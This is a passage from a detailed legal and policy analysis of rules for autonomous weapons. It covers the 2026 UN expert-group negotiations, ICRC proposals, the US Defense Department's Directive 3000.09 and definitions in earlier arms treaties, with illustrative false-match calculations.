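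Delegations disagreed more sharply about when people must exercise control. In 2025 the chair asked whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a system selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system starts operating, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. By the final week hardly anyone was asking for constant direct control. The ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which does not necessarily mean direct control over the weapon.

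Ireland proposed that people must remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered with the example of an air-defence system facing threats only seconds away, which leaves nobody time to intervene usefully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's software may be able to abort an attack after a person no longer can.

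In a good reply, Norway read the Irish wording to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, a person must be able to apply that judgement to the system at that moment. A judgement before activation may sometimes be enough, but not always, because Article 57 requires constant care, which can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change.

This makes flight time crucial for the radar-hunting munition if it has no radio link. If it strikes within ten minutes of launch, the commander's first judgement will probably still hold. If it circles for six hours above a road that refugees have started to use, somebody should reconsider the attack but has no way to stop it. On Norway's reading, the commander's mistake was to choose that weapon for a flight that long, so the duty to respond to later events also restricts what a commander may launch.

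Pakistan noticed a related weakness in the version on the screen. If people can satisfy the paragraph by determining in good faith that an attack will comply with IHL, the determination replaces control instead of guiding it. A diligent commander could then meet the requirement even with a weapon that nobody could restrain afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Israel objected that the same words demanded too much. It said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use and that the text should specify the lawful outcome, not the decision process.

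### What people must understand

Nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing what kinds of mistake it makes. 한겨레21 gives the example of software trained to recognise fighters carrying rifles. If it has actually learned to detect people holding long, thin objects, it may also pick out civilians with umbrellas or crutches. A commander who knows only that the software scored well in tests cannot judge whether it is safe to use on a rainy day.

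The December draft asked states to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, with the help of realistic testing and of training for commanders and operators. Later drafts added predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. On 2 September Russia, India and Israel questioned what some of these terms meant. The University of Nottingham's representative replied the next day with definitions from AI and robotics. Traceability, for instance, meant recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct them. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for a learning system. Pakistan agreed but said that nobody was asking for it.

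None of the four terms was kept. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the adopted elements rest on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". According to the United Nations transcript, he had explained on 3 September that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. But the change matters, because an army might satisfy "can be understood" by providing an excellent manual, even if its commanders never read it.

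The argument over the ban on unpredictable effects raised the same problem. Israel said that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States thought the ban duplicated the general duty to comply with international law. Austria found the concerns hard to understand because, in its view, the provision fully reflected existing law and had long been in the text without objection. Israel is right that commanders cannot foresee everything, but a commander who has no idea how a weapon will behave cannot make the reasonable assessment that Israel accepts is necessary.

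### The limits a commander can set

The practical content of the human-role paragraphs is mostly a list of limits. The chair described the list as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which had already mentioned target types, duration, geographical scope and scale.

A limit on target types takes effect before launch, when staff decide which target profiles to load. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A house becomes a military objective only while the enemy is using it for military purposes, and a sensor that recognises houses cannot detect that use. The December draft restricted the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC cites as an earlier version of its proposal, but the chair removed the restriction before the final session. The restriction would have been largely in line with existing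 practice because, according to Sari, forces have so far used automated systems mainly against military objectives by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent.

Limits on how long a weapon operates and over what area reduce the number of objects it will encounter and the time in which the situation can change. The ICRC stressed that the draft set no maximum for either. China nevertheless found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target.

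A cap on engagements makes the system stop after a set number of attacks until a person authorises more. Norway called this a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. The chair had dropped the wording on a cap because "scale of the operation" seemed to cover it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Nigeria, Portugal, Egypt, Ireland and the ICRC wanted the wording restored. A cap makes no difference for a munition with one warhead, but it matters a great deal for a gun with a full magazine or a launcher that can fire forty munitions.

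The December draft also required that forces be able to deactivate a system in time "and/or" that the system contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran out. China wanted a weaker duty to build in such capabilities "as needed" during development, and pointed out that some small weapons shut down automatically when they lose their connection.

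The clause on mission parameters protects all the other limits. If software can extend its own search area, the commander's limit on that area is not binding. Israel objected that a system might lawfully update itself within legal and technical bounds that people had set beforehand, with nobody involved in real time. This objection could probably be reconciled with the clause, as long as the bounds themselves stay fixed.

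States also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. Israel, South Korea, the United States and Canada regarded it as a set of tools to use where suitable. The ICRC and Egypt insisted that every measure applied to every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Norway praised the chair's opening words for leaving open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. That ambiguity helped to produce consensus, but a military lawyer writing orders will have to decide whether the measures are mandatory.

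### A worked example

The following figures are purely illustrative. A commander plans to send the munition over 100 square kilometres of countryside. Apart from the enemy's radars, the area contains 0.3 objects per square kilometre that emit signals of a roughly similar sort, such as weather or airfield radars. Tests suggest that the software will wrongly match 2% of these with the stored profile. The expected number of false matches is:

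density × area × false-match rate = 0.3 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.6

If the commander cuts the search area to 25 square kilometres, the result falls to 0.15. The table shows the effects of some other decisions. The last column assumes that false matches occur independently, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of false matches.

| Use of the same munition | Non-target objects met | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
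|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 25 km² | 7.5 | 2% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 100 km², long flight in which 20 more objects arrive | 50 | 2% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 100 km², target type with fewer civilian lookalikes | 30 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 6% |

The weapon is the same in every row, so a system-based rule that covered only its capabilities would treat all four missions alike. A role-based rule could allow the second and fourth while forbidding the first and third. IHL has no threshold for false matches, however, so the numbers alone cannot determine which missions are lawful. A lawyer would also want to know how many people are near each object, what the attack would achieve, and whether the commander had a more accurate weapon available. The munition also has only one warhead, so it may hit a real radar before it meets anything it would mistake for one.

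A limit on area is of little use unless the commander also knows what the area contains. Over a town with 12 similar emitters per square kilometre, the smaller search area would produce 12 × 25 × 0.02 = 6 expected false matches, ten times as many as the larger area of countryside. The false-match rate could also be wrong if the tests took place somewhere with different equipment or weather.

### When verification of the target ends

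Under Article 57, anyone planning an attack or deciding on one must verify, as far as is feasible, that the target is a military objective. The same duty exists in customary law, so it also binds states outside the Protocol. A crew firing at one radar it has already chosen must check that radar before launch. The duty is harder to apply when the commander has approved a category of target and the weapon will find the individual target. The United Nations transcript of the last evening records the chair's understanding that paragraph 25 covers a weapon used in this way.

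Sari reports that the ICRC thinks the operator must complete verification before activating the weapon. The ICRC also holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If people must make the whole legal assessment, and nobody will be in touch with the weapon after launch, they have to make it before launch. The commander then needs good grounds to believe that whatever in the area matches the profile will be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. Such grounds are much easier to establish for military objectives by nature, which helps explain why the ICRC wants to limit the weapons to them.

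Sari argues that nobody can complete the duty at activation, because it attaches to the actual person or object that the weapon will attack. He divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and establishing which person or object is the target. With the radar-hunting munition, staff can do much of the first three in advance. They can collect intelligence, test it against other sources, and conclude that this model of radar is a military objective. They cannot say which radar the munition will attack until it finds one, so the duty remains incomplete until then.

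Sari then traces how people and machines share these elements in two contrasting configurations modelled on real systems. How much the sharing matters in practice depends largely on timing and on who can still intervene. When a ship's crew switches on an automatic gun as missiles approach, the gun selects which missile to fire at, but only seconds pass, the targets are plainly weapons, and the crew can usually switch the gun off. A munition that circles for hours without a communications link also selects its own target, but it does so long after the staff did their part and with nobody watching.

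His reading also affects proportionality. Commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage only for attacks on military objectives, so they have to verify the target first. If verification is incomplete at launch, the proportionality assessment is incomplete too.

The ICRC's position gives commanders a clear instruction not to launch without verifying first. Its weakness is that verifying a category of target doesn't establish that each target in it is military. A commander can correctly judge that a radar model is military and still not know that the enemy has given this particular one to a civilian airport. Sari's account fits the wording of Article 57 better, but it means someone still has a duty during the flight. Either a person must keep a link to the weapon, or the weapon must do part of the check itself, and the second option conflicts with the ICRC's rule against delegating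 legal assessments.

A state that uses munitions without links would probably argue that nothing more is "feasible" after launch. That argument is inadequate because the state chose a weapon without a link, and Article 57 also requires care in choosing the means of attack. In practice, Sari's view could be stricter than the ICRC's if it obliges forces to keep a link, or looser if it lets software finish a check that the ICRC would require people to complete before launch. Under either view, a commander would need to know how long an advance assessment remains valid after activation. Sari cites a 2021 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that left this question open.

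### Whether the duty is too vague

Words such as "appropriate", "adequately" and "indirectly" can be used to excuse almost anything. Bangladesh warned that "indirect" control could become merely remote or procedural, and Nigeria warned that it could become nominal. Ukraine observed that control and judgement were still not fully defined. It said that leaving out a definition can be a deliberate strategy, but that those who adopt it should recognise that some actors could use the gap to act against the law.

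The usual reply is that IHL already works this way. Proportionality depends on the word "excessive" and precautions on "feasible", and nobody has quantified either. Ukraine itself pointed to the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied when judging past attacks. The test is what a competent commander would have done with the information available at the time. Canada wanted to include that idea by referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Singapore likewise noted that the legal standard concerns what can be foreseen at the moment of decision and does not require perfect prediction.

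The reply is fair, but it proves less than its supporters suggest. Armed forces have had decades to give "feasible" a practical meaning through manuals, training and court judgments. They have much less experience deciding how long a munition may search by itself, and a court judging such a decision will find few precedents. The limits on targets, area and time help because they turn a vague duty into factual questions, although proving the answers afterwards is a separate problem. The questions are which profiles the staff loaded, how large an area the commander allowed, and when the weapon had to stop.

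Israel's objection about outcomes is harder to answer than the complaint about vague words. Proportionality and distinction determine which attacks are unlawful and mostly leave each state to organise how the decision is made. A duty of human judgement and control regulates more of that process. Denmark conceded that IHL contains no explicit rule of this kind, but argued that complying with existing rules when using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement. This argument is convincing for present weapons, which cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It would be less convincing if a machine could one day do this more reliably than a commander. States that still wanted to keep people in the decision would then need a reason beyond compliance with existing law. Norway began to offer one when it spoke of retaining a central role for humans in the use of force.

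## Proposals that combine a weapon class with duties on people

Almost every proposal combines rules about weapons with duties on people. Governments that want to ban some autonomous weapons also want commanders to control the rest, and armed forces that prefer to talk about judgement still sort their weapons into categories. The proposals differ mainly in whether they start with the weapon's class or with people's duties. Under the September 2026 elements, a lawyer classifies the weapon first, and people have special duties only if it falls within the class. The US Defense Department starts with a duty that covers nearly every weapon with autonomous functions, then uses the weapon's class to decide how much review it needs. Some campaigners want a duty of human control over any use of force, without classifying the weapon at all.

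The order matters most for a weapon that narrowly misses the definition.

### The definition as a gate

In the September elements, the provisions on control and human judgement, testing, training and accountability apply only to weapons that meet the conditions in paragraph 25. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS had the same structure. After the definition, it made a few statements about all weapons, for instance that IHL governs past, present and future ones, but its prohibitions and its measures for human control applied only to lethal autonomous weapon systems.

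Many governments want a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, in which states would prohibit some outright and restrict how forces use the others. The ICRC (2026) explains that the aim is to stop only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons.

Switzerland judged the chair's draft of 3 September 2026 partly against the two-tier approach. On a first reading, it said the draft kept the approach's "essential logic", according to the United Nations transcript. The adopted elements are structured as a two-tier instrument but have little in the first tier, because the group dropped the ban on unpredictable weapons and mostly repeated existing law.

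### The ICRC's bans and limits

The ICRC set out the best-known version of the two-tier approach in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that apply force to people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it suggested limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on the situations in which forces use them. It also suggested requiring human supervision and timely intervention.

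Its August 2026 working paper turned much of this into amendments to the July draft of the elements. If states adopted them, a military lawyer would have to ask roughly these questions:

1. Does the weapon fall within paragraph 25? If not, the lawyer can stop and apply ordinary IHL.
2. Can its users anticipate and limit its effects in this attack, as IHL requires? If not, they may not use it.
3. Is it designed or used to target people? If so, the weapon is prohibited.
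4. Is the target a military objective by nature, such as a tank or a military radar? If not, the weapon may not attack it.
5. Have people set the required limits and kept the required judgement and control?

The radar-hunting munition described earlier is inside the class because its profile represents a radar, not a person, and a military radar is a military objective by nature. It would probably pass the second question over well-surveyed countryside, which leaves the commander's choices about area and flight time. The same munition could fail the second question over a city whose emitters nobody has mapped.

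Even the proposed bans depend partly on how a weapon is used. The ICRC's proposed text covers systems "designed or used" to target people, and JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those whose operators cannot predict the outcome "either by design or during use". Someone in the field therefore has to check how a weapon is used, even if the manufacturer has checked its design.

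The fourth question covers a gap left by the third. If staff load a profile of a pickup truck that an armed group often drives, the ban on targeting people might not apply, because the profile represents an object, even though the strike would kill whoever was inside. The limit to military objectives by nature would rule out this attack, because a pickup becomes a military objective only through its use. That limit would not protect a tank crew, since a tank is a military objective by nature.

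The ICRC argues that the ban on unpredictable effects applies the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. It says the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would add to IHL, and that these additions are needed so that the text "does not merely restate" it. The ICRC still considered the July draft, which had neither addition, a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

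The limit on targets would mostly preserve current practice, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns of a trend towards looser limits on where forces may use these weapons and what they may target. The ban on targeting people also has an ethical basis. JURIST reports an ICRC expert's objection that such weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations, which would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

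### The gate problem

In a gated rule, every special duty depends on whether the weapon falls in the regulated class. A small change to a weapon, such as adding a nominal approval button, can take it out of the class and remove all of those duties at once, including the ban on targeting people and the limits on area and time. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles stays in the class, though most people would worry about it less than about the modified weapon.

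If an instrument lists the human control that autonomous weapons need to comply with IHL, a defence lawyer might argue that weapons outside its scope need less. Drafters could address this risk with a clause preserving all existing duties, but that clause would not extend the instrument's new duties to those weapons.

The seriousness of the problem depends on how much the instrument adds to existing law. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia and several other states submitted *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems* to the GGE. According to the draft's full title, its measures are based on IHL. It would prohibit systems that cannot be used lawfully, systems designed to attack civilians, and autonomous functions designed to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. Other articles explain how to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions. The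 draft contains no general ban on targeting people and does not limit targets to military objectives by nature.

A state whose weapon fell just outside the draft articles would gain very little, because existing IHL forbids nearly all the same conduct. If the ICRC's additions became law, the same state would escape a ban. The definition of the weapon class is therefore fairly harmless when the rules attached to it are mild, but states have more incentive to keep their weapons outside it as the rules become stricter. Supporters of the draft articles can reasonably say that the articles avoid this problem, but the articles do so by omitting most of what their critics want from a new instrument.

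Applying rules only to a defined class of weapons still has advantages, because states can agree on strict rules more easily when the rules cover few weapons, and a ban needs a definition of what it bans. A broader definition would leave fewer weapons outside the rules, but it would also cover the homing missiles that many delegations worked to keep out.

### Duties first, review second

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is an internal policy that binds the American armed forces and creates no obligation towards other states. It requires designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also test the weapons realistically, train their operators and carry out legal reviews.

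The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, weapons that an operator guides by laser or wire, and cyber capabilities. It still covers much more than paragraph 25 does, because it applies to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which include most homing missiles.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no more input from an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive defines such a group more carefully than the June 2026 draft of the elements did, including a particular formation of tanks but not a particular model of tank.

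One of the two definitions depends on what a weapon can do, and the other on what its users intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The Altius can avoid the additional review if the Pentagon does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

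That review requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the services field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the under secretary responsible for research at the first and the one responsible for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. They also check how the design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target.

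Four categories do not need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again engaging only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

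The Pentagon's exemptions resemble the ICRC's limits, since most depend on human supervision, a defensive task or a target that is not a person. But the ICRC would prohibit an autonomous weapon designed to attack people, while the Pentagon would send it to three officials, who could approve it.

The other obligations still apply to an exempt weapon. The crew of an automatic ship's gun, for example, still needs training and an understandable display, and officials must record why the gun is exempt. Keeping these obligations is the main advantage over a gated rule. If officials put a weapon in the wrong category, the weapon goes without a review, but the commander must still exercise the same judgement.

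The weakness is the loose wording of the duty everyone owes. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes similar wording in a British commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

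Outsiders mostly can't see how officials apply the phrase in the review, so the review does less to clarify it than it could. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision clarified the process with a flowchart and a working group but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy is a useful model for structuring a rule, but it is poor evidence that the rule restrains anyone, because the same department writes, applies and can waive it.

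### Whether the directive has changed since January 2023

The 2023 version of the directive replaced one from 2012, and a further revision is due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its report in Geneva.

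The January 2023 directive is the latest known version. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, though an unpublicized revision may exist. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive has never before had a fixed revision schedule. A yearly review lets the Pentagon keep its categories current, but it could just as easily use one to widen the exemptions.

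*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would write the review process into law and specify what human judgement requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was not certain that the Senate text would become law.

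The Senate text would change the American standard more than it appears to. At present, people can exercise all of the "appropriate" judgement before launch. A munition with no radio link would have difficulty meeting a requirement for supervision and a means of termination, unless officials accepted a self-destruct timer as enough. The duty would still cover a wide range of weapons, but part of it would become a technical requirement on the machine.

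### A duty for every use of force

Some campaigners object to starting from autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that the talks' heavy focus on legal compliance risks playing down the wider importance of human control over force. The coalition's 2019 treaty outline had included a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The outline tied that obligation to conduct instead of technology so that it would cover cases the specific provisions missed.

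The case for a general duty is strong. People want human control because somebody should decide to use force against a particular target and answer for that decision, and this reason does not depend on how the weapon's software works. IHL already requires proportionality and precautions whatever weapon the attacker uses. A manufacturer gains nothing by adding a nominal approval button, because the duty applies regardless of how the weapon is classified. The duty also adds little burden where control is already good. For example, a soldier who aims a rifle at an enemy fighter in plain view already meets it.

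The main objection is that a general duty would change the law for every weapon. An artillery crew may never see its target and cannot recall a shell, and a cruise missile can fly for an hour or more towards coordinates that someone chose that morning. The duty would outlaw much of what armies do now if control means being able to intervene until impact, but it may add little to the precautions that Article 57 already requires if careful planning is enough. Either way, governments would have to review manuals and training for weapons that have drawn no complaints in the Geneva talks, whose mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons.

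Supporters can reply that although an artillery crew cannot recall a shell, the commander has chosen where it will land, to within a known error, and it lands within a minute or two. The commander of a searching munition does not know exactly where or when it will strike, and so must compensate with better information or tighter limits. On this view, planning can be sufficient control for one weapon and insufficient for another under the same standard.

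This answer seems right, but the new work would fall almost entirely on weapons that choose their targets after launch, and officials would soon want guidance for those weapons in particular. That guidance would bring back a weapon class, though only to explain the duty and not to decide who owes it. The campaign also needs a class because it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and a ban has to define what it prohibits.

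### One drone attack under each design

Just Security describes a case that tests all of these proposals. A reconnaissance aircraft sees a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of armed drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have split up to seek cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may now search for the tanks one by one.

A rough calculation shows how much the situation may have changed. If the tanks can move at speed v for a time t in any direction, they could be anywhere within an area of

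A = π(vt)²

At an illustrative speed of 20 kilometres an hour, the search area grows from about 9 square kilometres after 5 minutes to about 140 after 20. The drones' target profile describes a type of tank, so they cannot use it to identify which unit a tank belongs to. In the larger area they may find tanks from another enemy unit, or a tank whose crew is surrendering.

Under the September elements, the lawyer must first decide whether the drones are in the class. If the adopted text kept the June exclusion for a specific group of targets, the drones were outside the class at launch, because the brigade had chosen a particular formation. After the tanks scattered, one lawyer could argue that the group was still the one the brigade chose, and another that the drones were now selecting from every tank of that type in the area. The special duties might therefore begin in mid-flight, too late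 to plan for them. Without the exclusion, the drones were probably in the class from the start.

The ICRC's additions would make no difference here, since tanks are military objectives by nature. But suppose the brigade had been chasing a convoy of armed pickup trucks. If the weapon fell inside the class, the limit on targets would forbid the attack. If the exclusion applied, the brigade would only have to comply with ordinary IHL, under which the attack might well be lawful.

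Under Directive 3000.09, the drones are semi-autonomous at launch, because the directive lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group. Once they search a wide area for any tank that fits the profile, they are arguably working as autonomous weapons. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon that way, and a brigade can hardly obtain three senior signatures while its drones are in the air. The directive addresses this by requiring that both semi-autonomous and autonomous drones be designed to stop or ask for more input when they cannot complete the attack as intended.

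A general duty would require the commander to know enough, and set tight enough limits, to keep real control over the attack. It would not require anyone to classify the weapon. An order to search only within one kilometre of the last sighting and to stop after five minutes might satisfy this duty, but an order to find and destroy tanks until the batteries ran out probably would not.

The last column of the table shows the same case, except that a soldier must approve each strike within a few seconds, based on a poor picture.

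| Design | Tanks still together | Tanks scattered, drones keep searching | Hurried approval of each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 elements | Outside the class if the exclusion survived, otherwise probably inside | Disputed with the exclusion, probably inside without it | Probably outside the class, so no special duties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous, so the judgement standard applies without senior review | Arguably autonomous, so senior approval is needed too | Semi-autonomous, but the display must support an informed decision |
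| General duty of human control | Probably met | Depends on the limits and the age of the information | Probably not met by the approval alone |

If the brigade had no drones and fired unguided artillery shells at the place where the tanks had been 20 minutes earlier, neither the elements nor the directive would apply. Ordinary IHL would still require the commander to consider who might be there now. Only a general duty of human control would add to that requirement, and its supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether it should.

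## Writing rules that do not depend on a particular technology

A general duty of human control would apply equally to the brigade's shells and its drones. Diplomats who call a rule technology-neutral often mean something more modest, and the term has at least three meanings. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the September 2026 preparatory meeting that the definition in paragraph 25 "seeks to withstand the test of time". Whether it succeeds depends partly on the sense in which it is technology-neutral.

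### Three meanings of "technology-neutral"

When people say a rule does not depend on a particular technology, they most often mean that it names no technique. A rule about weapons that use machine learning fails this test, while a rule about weapons that select their own targets passes. The United States, in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), urged the GGE not to specify levels of autonomy or types of machine reasoning, and thought it especially unwise to define artificial intelligence. Specialists already used many competing classifications, and new developments could make any list obsolete. The paper compared a weapon's software to rocket fuel. Whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel makes no legal difference, and on this view the kind of algorithm should not either.

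The comparison works for definitions but is misleading about duties. Changing a rocket's fuel rarely affects which object it hits, but changing a weapon's algorithm can, so a commander who must foresee the weapon's mistakes needs to know something about how it recognises targets.

A rule can also be neutral over time if it covers both weapons already in service and those not yet invented. The group's mandate is not clearly neutral in this sense, because it concerns "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". Sari notes that the Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, so a government could argue that it is not an emerging technology, even if it fits paragraph 25.

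In the strictest sense, a rule does not depend on a particular technology if it treats all means of attack the same. Proportionality does this, but a system-based rule cannot, because it gives one class of weapons special treatment. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the United States gave arguments for both approaches. It warned that restrictions on new autonomous weapons could favour older "dumb" weapons that put civilians at greater risk. But it also called autonomous weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons", because people can rely on them to select and engage targets, and added that designers can address some targeting questions during development.

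A rule that treats all means of attack the same must also name no technique and apply to old and new weapons alike. But a rule can meet both of those conditions without treating all means of attack the same. Paragraph 25 names no technique, and its main sentence sets no cut-off date, yet it does not cover an ordinary artillery shell. A ban on all laser weapons would apply to old and new weapons alike but would name a technique. A ban on autonomous weapons fielded after 2030 would name no technique but would not cover an identical weapon fielded in 2029.

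### How earlier treaties define a weapon

According to Sari, no major treaty on armed conflict gives a general definition of "weapon". Existing definitions cover particular categories of weapon, and drafters have written them in quite different ways.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the weapons it bans by both technology and design purpose. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the United States opposed a protocol that January. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. The purpose test probably made agreement easier nine months later, since it still allows lasers intended to disrupt an enemy's optical equipment.

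The protocol would not cover a weapon that blinded people with intense light from a source other than a laser. That gap seems to have mattered little, probably because a laser is by far the most practical way to blind someone from a distance. Autonomous targeting has no single dominant technology, so a rule that named one would leave a much larger gap.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions relies partly on numbers. It covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but it exempts a munition that has all of these features:

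- fewer than ten submunitions
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition
- submunitions that are each designed to detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each submunition
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each submunition

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb* explains that a munition with only four of the five characteristics required for exclusion is still a cluster munition. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions* says that the definition was meant to exclude sensor-fused munitions, which release a few submunitions with infrared sensors and are more reliable.

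The limits suited the products of the time. If a manufacturer used better electronics to cut a submunition's weight from 4.5 to 3.5 kilograms, the munition would lose its exemption, even if the lighter version were more accurate and failed less often. The word "electronic" also specifies a technique, so a dependable mechanical self-destruct device would not qualify.

To qualify for the cluster treaty's exemption, a submunition must find its own target. In 2008 states regarded automatic target detection as a way to protect civilians, because the alternative was to scatter explosives over a wide area. If the talks on autonomous weapons produced a rule restricting all such detection, it would discourage a feature that the cluster treaty encourages. The GGE did borrow from that treaty, though not its numerical method. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*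 (Acheson, 2026) reports the chair's explanation that the December 2025 draft's clause on keeping some prohibited weapons came from the cluster treaty.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans a class of weapon, but it defines that class by the human role, namely who sets off the explosion. It prohibits mines designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. A directional mine, for example, is a block of explosive that throws steel balls to one side. The treaty allows a soldier to watch a path and fire the mine by wire. If the soldier attaches a tripwire so that the victim sets it off, the same device becomes a prohibited mine. The treaty treats a tripwire, an infrared beam and a camera with recognition software the same way, so its definition has continued to work well as new sensors have appeared.

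The ICRC uses the same three words, "presence, proximity or contact", in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover some weapons that the Mine Ban Treaty does not. That treaty applies to munitions placed under, on or near the ground or another surface, so it would probably not cover an armed drone that hovers high above a path and attacks whoever appears.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention uses a purpose test. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but not in an artillery shell. The test also covers a new nerve agent as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon. The convention's lists of chemicals, which help inspectors, go out of date more easily. The purpose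 test already covered the Novichok nerve agents, but states added them to the lists only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

A purpose test would be less useful for autonomous weapons. The quantity of a chemical is evidence of what its holder intends, because research does not require tonnes of nerve agent. Software provides no comparable evidence, and a munition has a military purpose anyway.

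All four treaties refer at some point to what a weapon is designed to do or what somebody intends to do with it. The GGE decided against this. Shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September, the chair stated for the record that paragraph 25 depends on a system's capability, not its primary function or design purpose. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the class by calling it mainly a surveillance drone. But the capability test also makes the class larger, which gives governments more reason to ask for exemptions.

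### Three weapons that do the same job

Suppose a navy wants to sink enemy warships that enter a strait. Its crews will not know in advance which ship they will hit, and they can choose between three weapons:

- a magnetic-influence mine on the seabed, which explodes when a passing steel hull changes the magnetic field by more than a set amount
- a missile that circles over the strait, with a seeker that follows hand-coded rules about the length of a ship and the strength of its radar echo
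- an identical missile whose seeker uses a neural network, software that engineers have trained on thousands of images of warships and other vessels

All three attack when

s(x) ≥ τ

where x is the sensor reading, s(x) is a score for how well the reading fits the stored profile, and τ is the threshold for an attack. For the mine, the score is simply the change in the magnetic field. For the hand-coded seeker, it can be 1 if the reading meets every condition and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 1. The neural network calculates its score from millions of numbers that its designers set through training and did not choose one by one.

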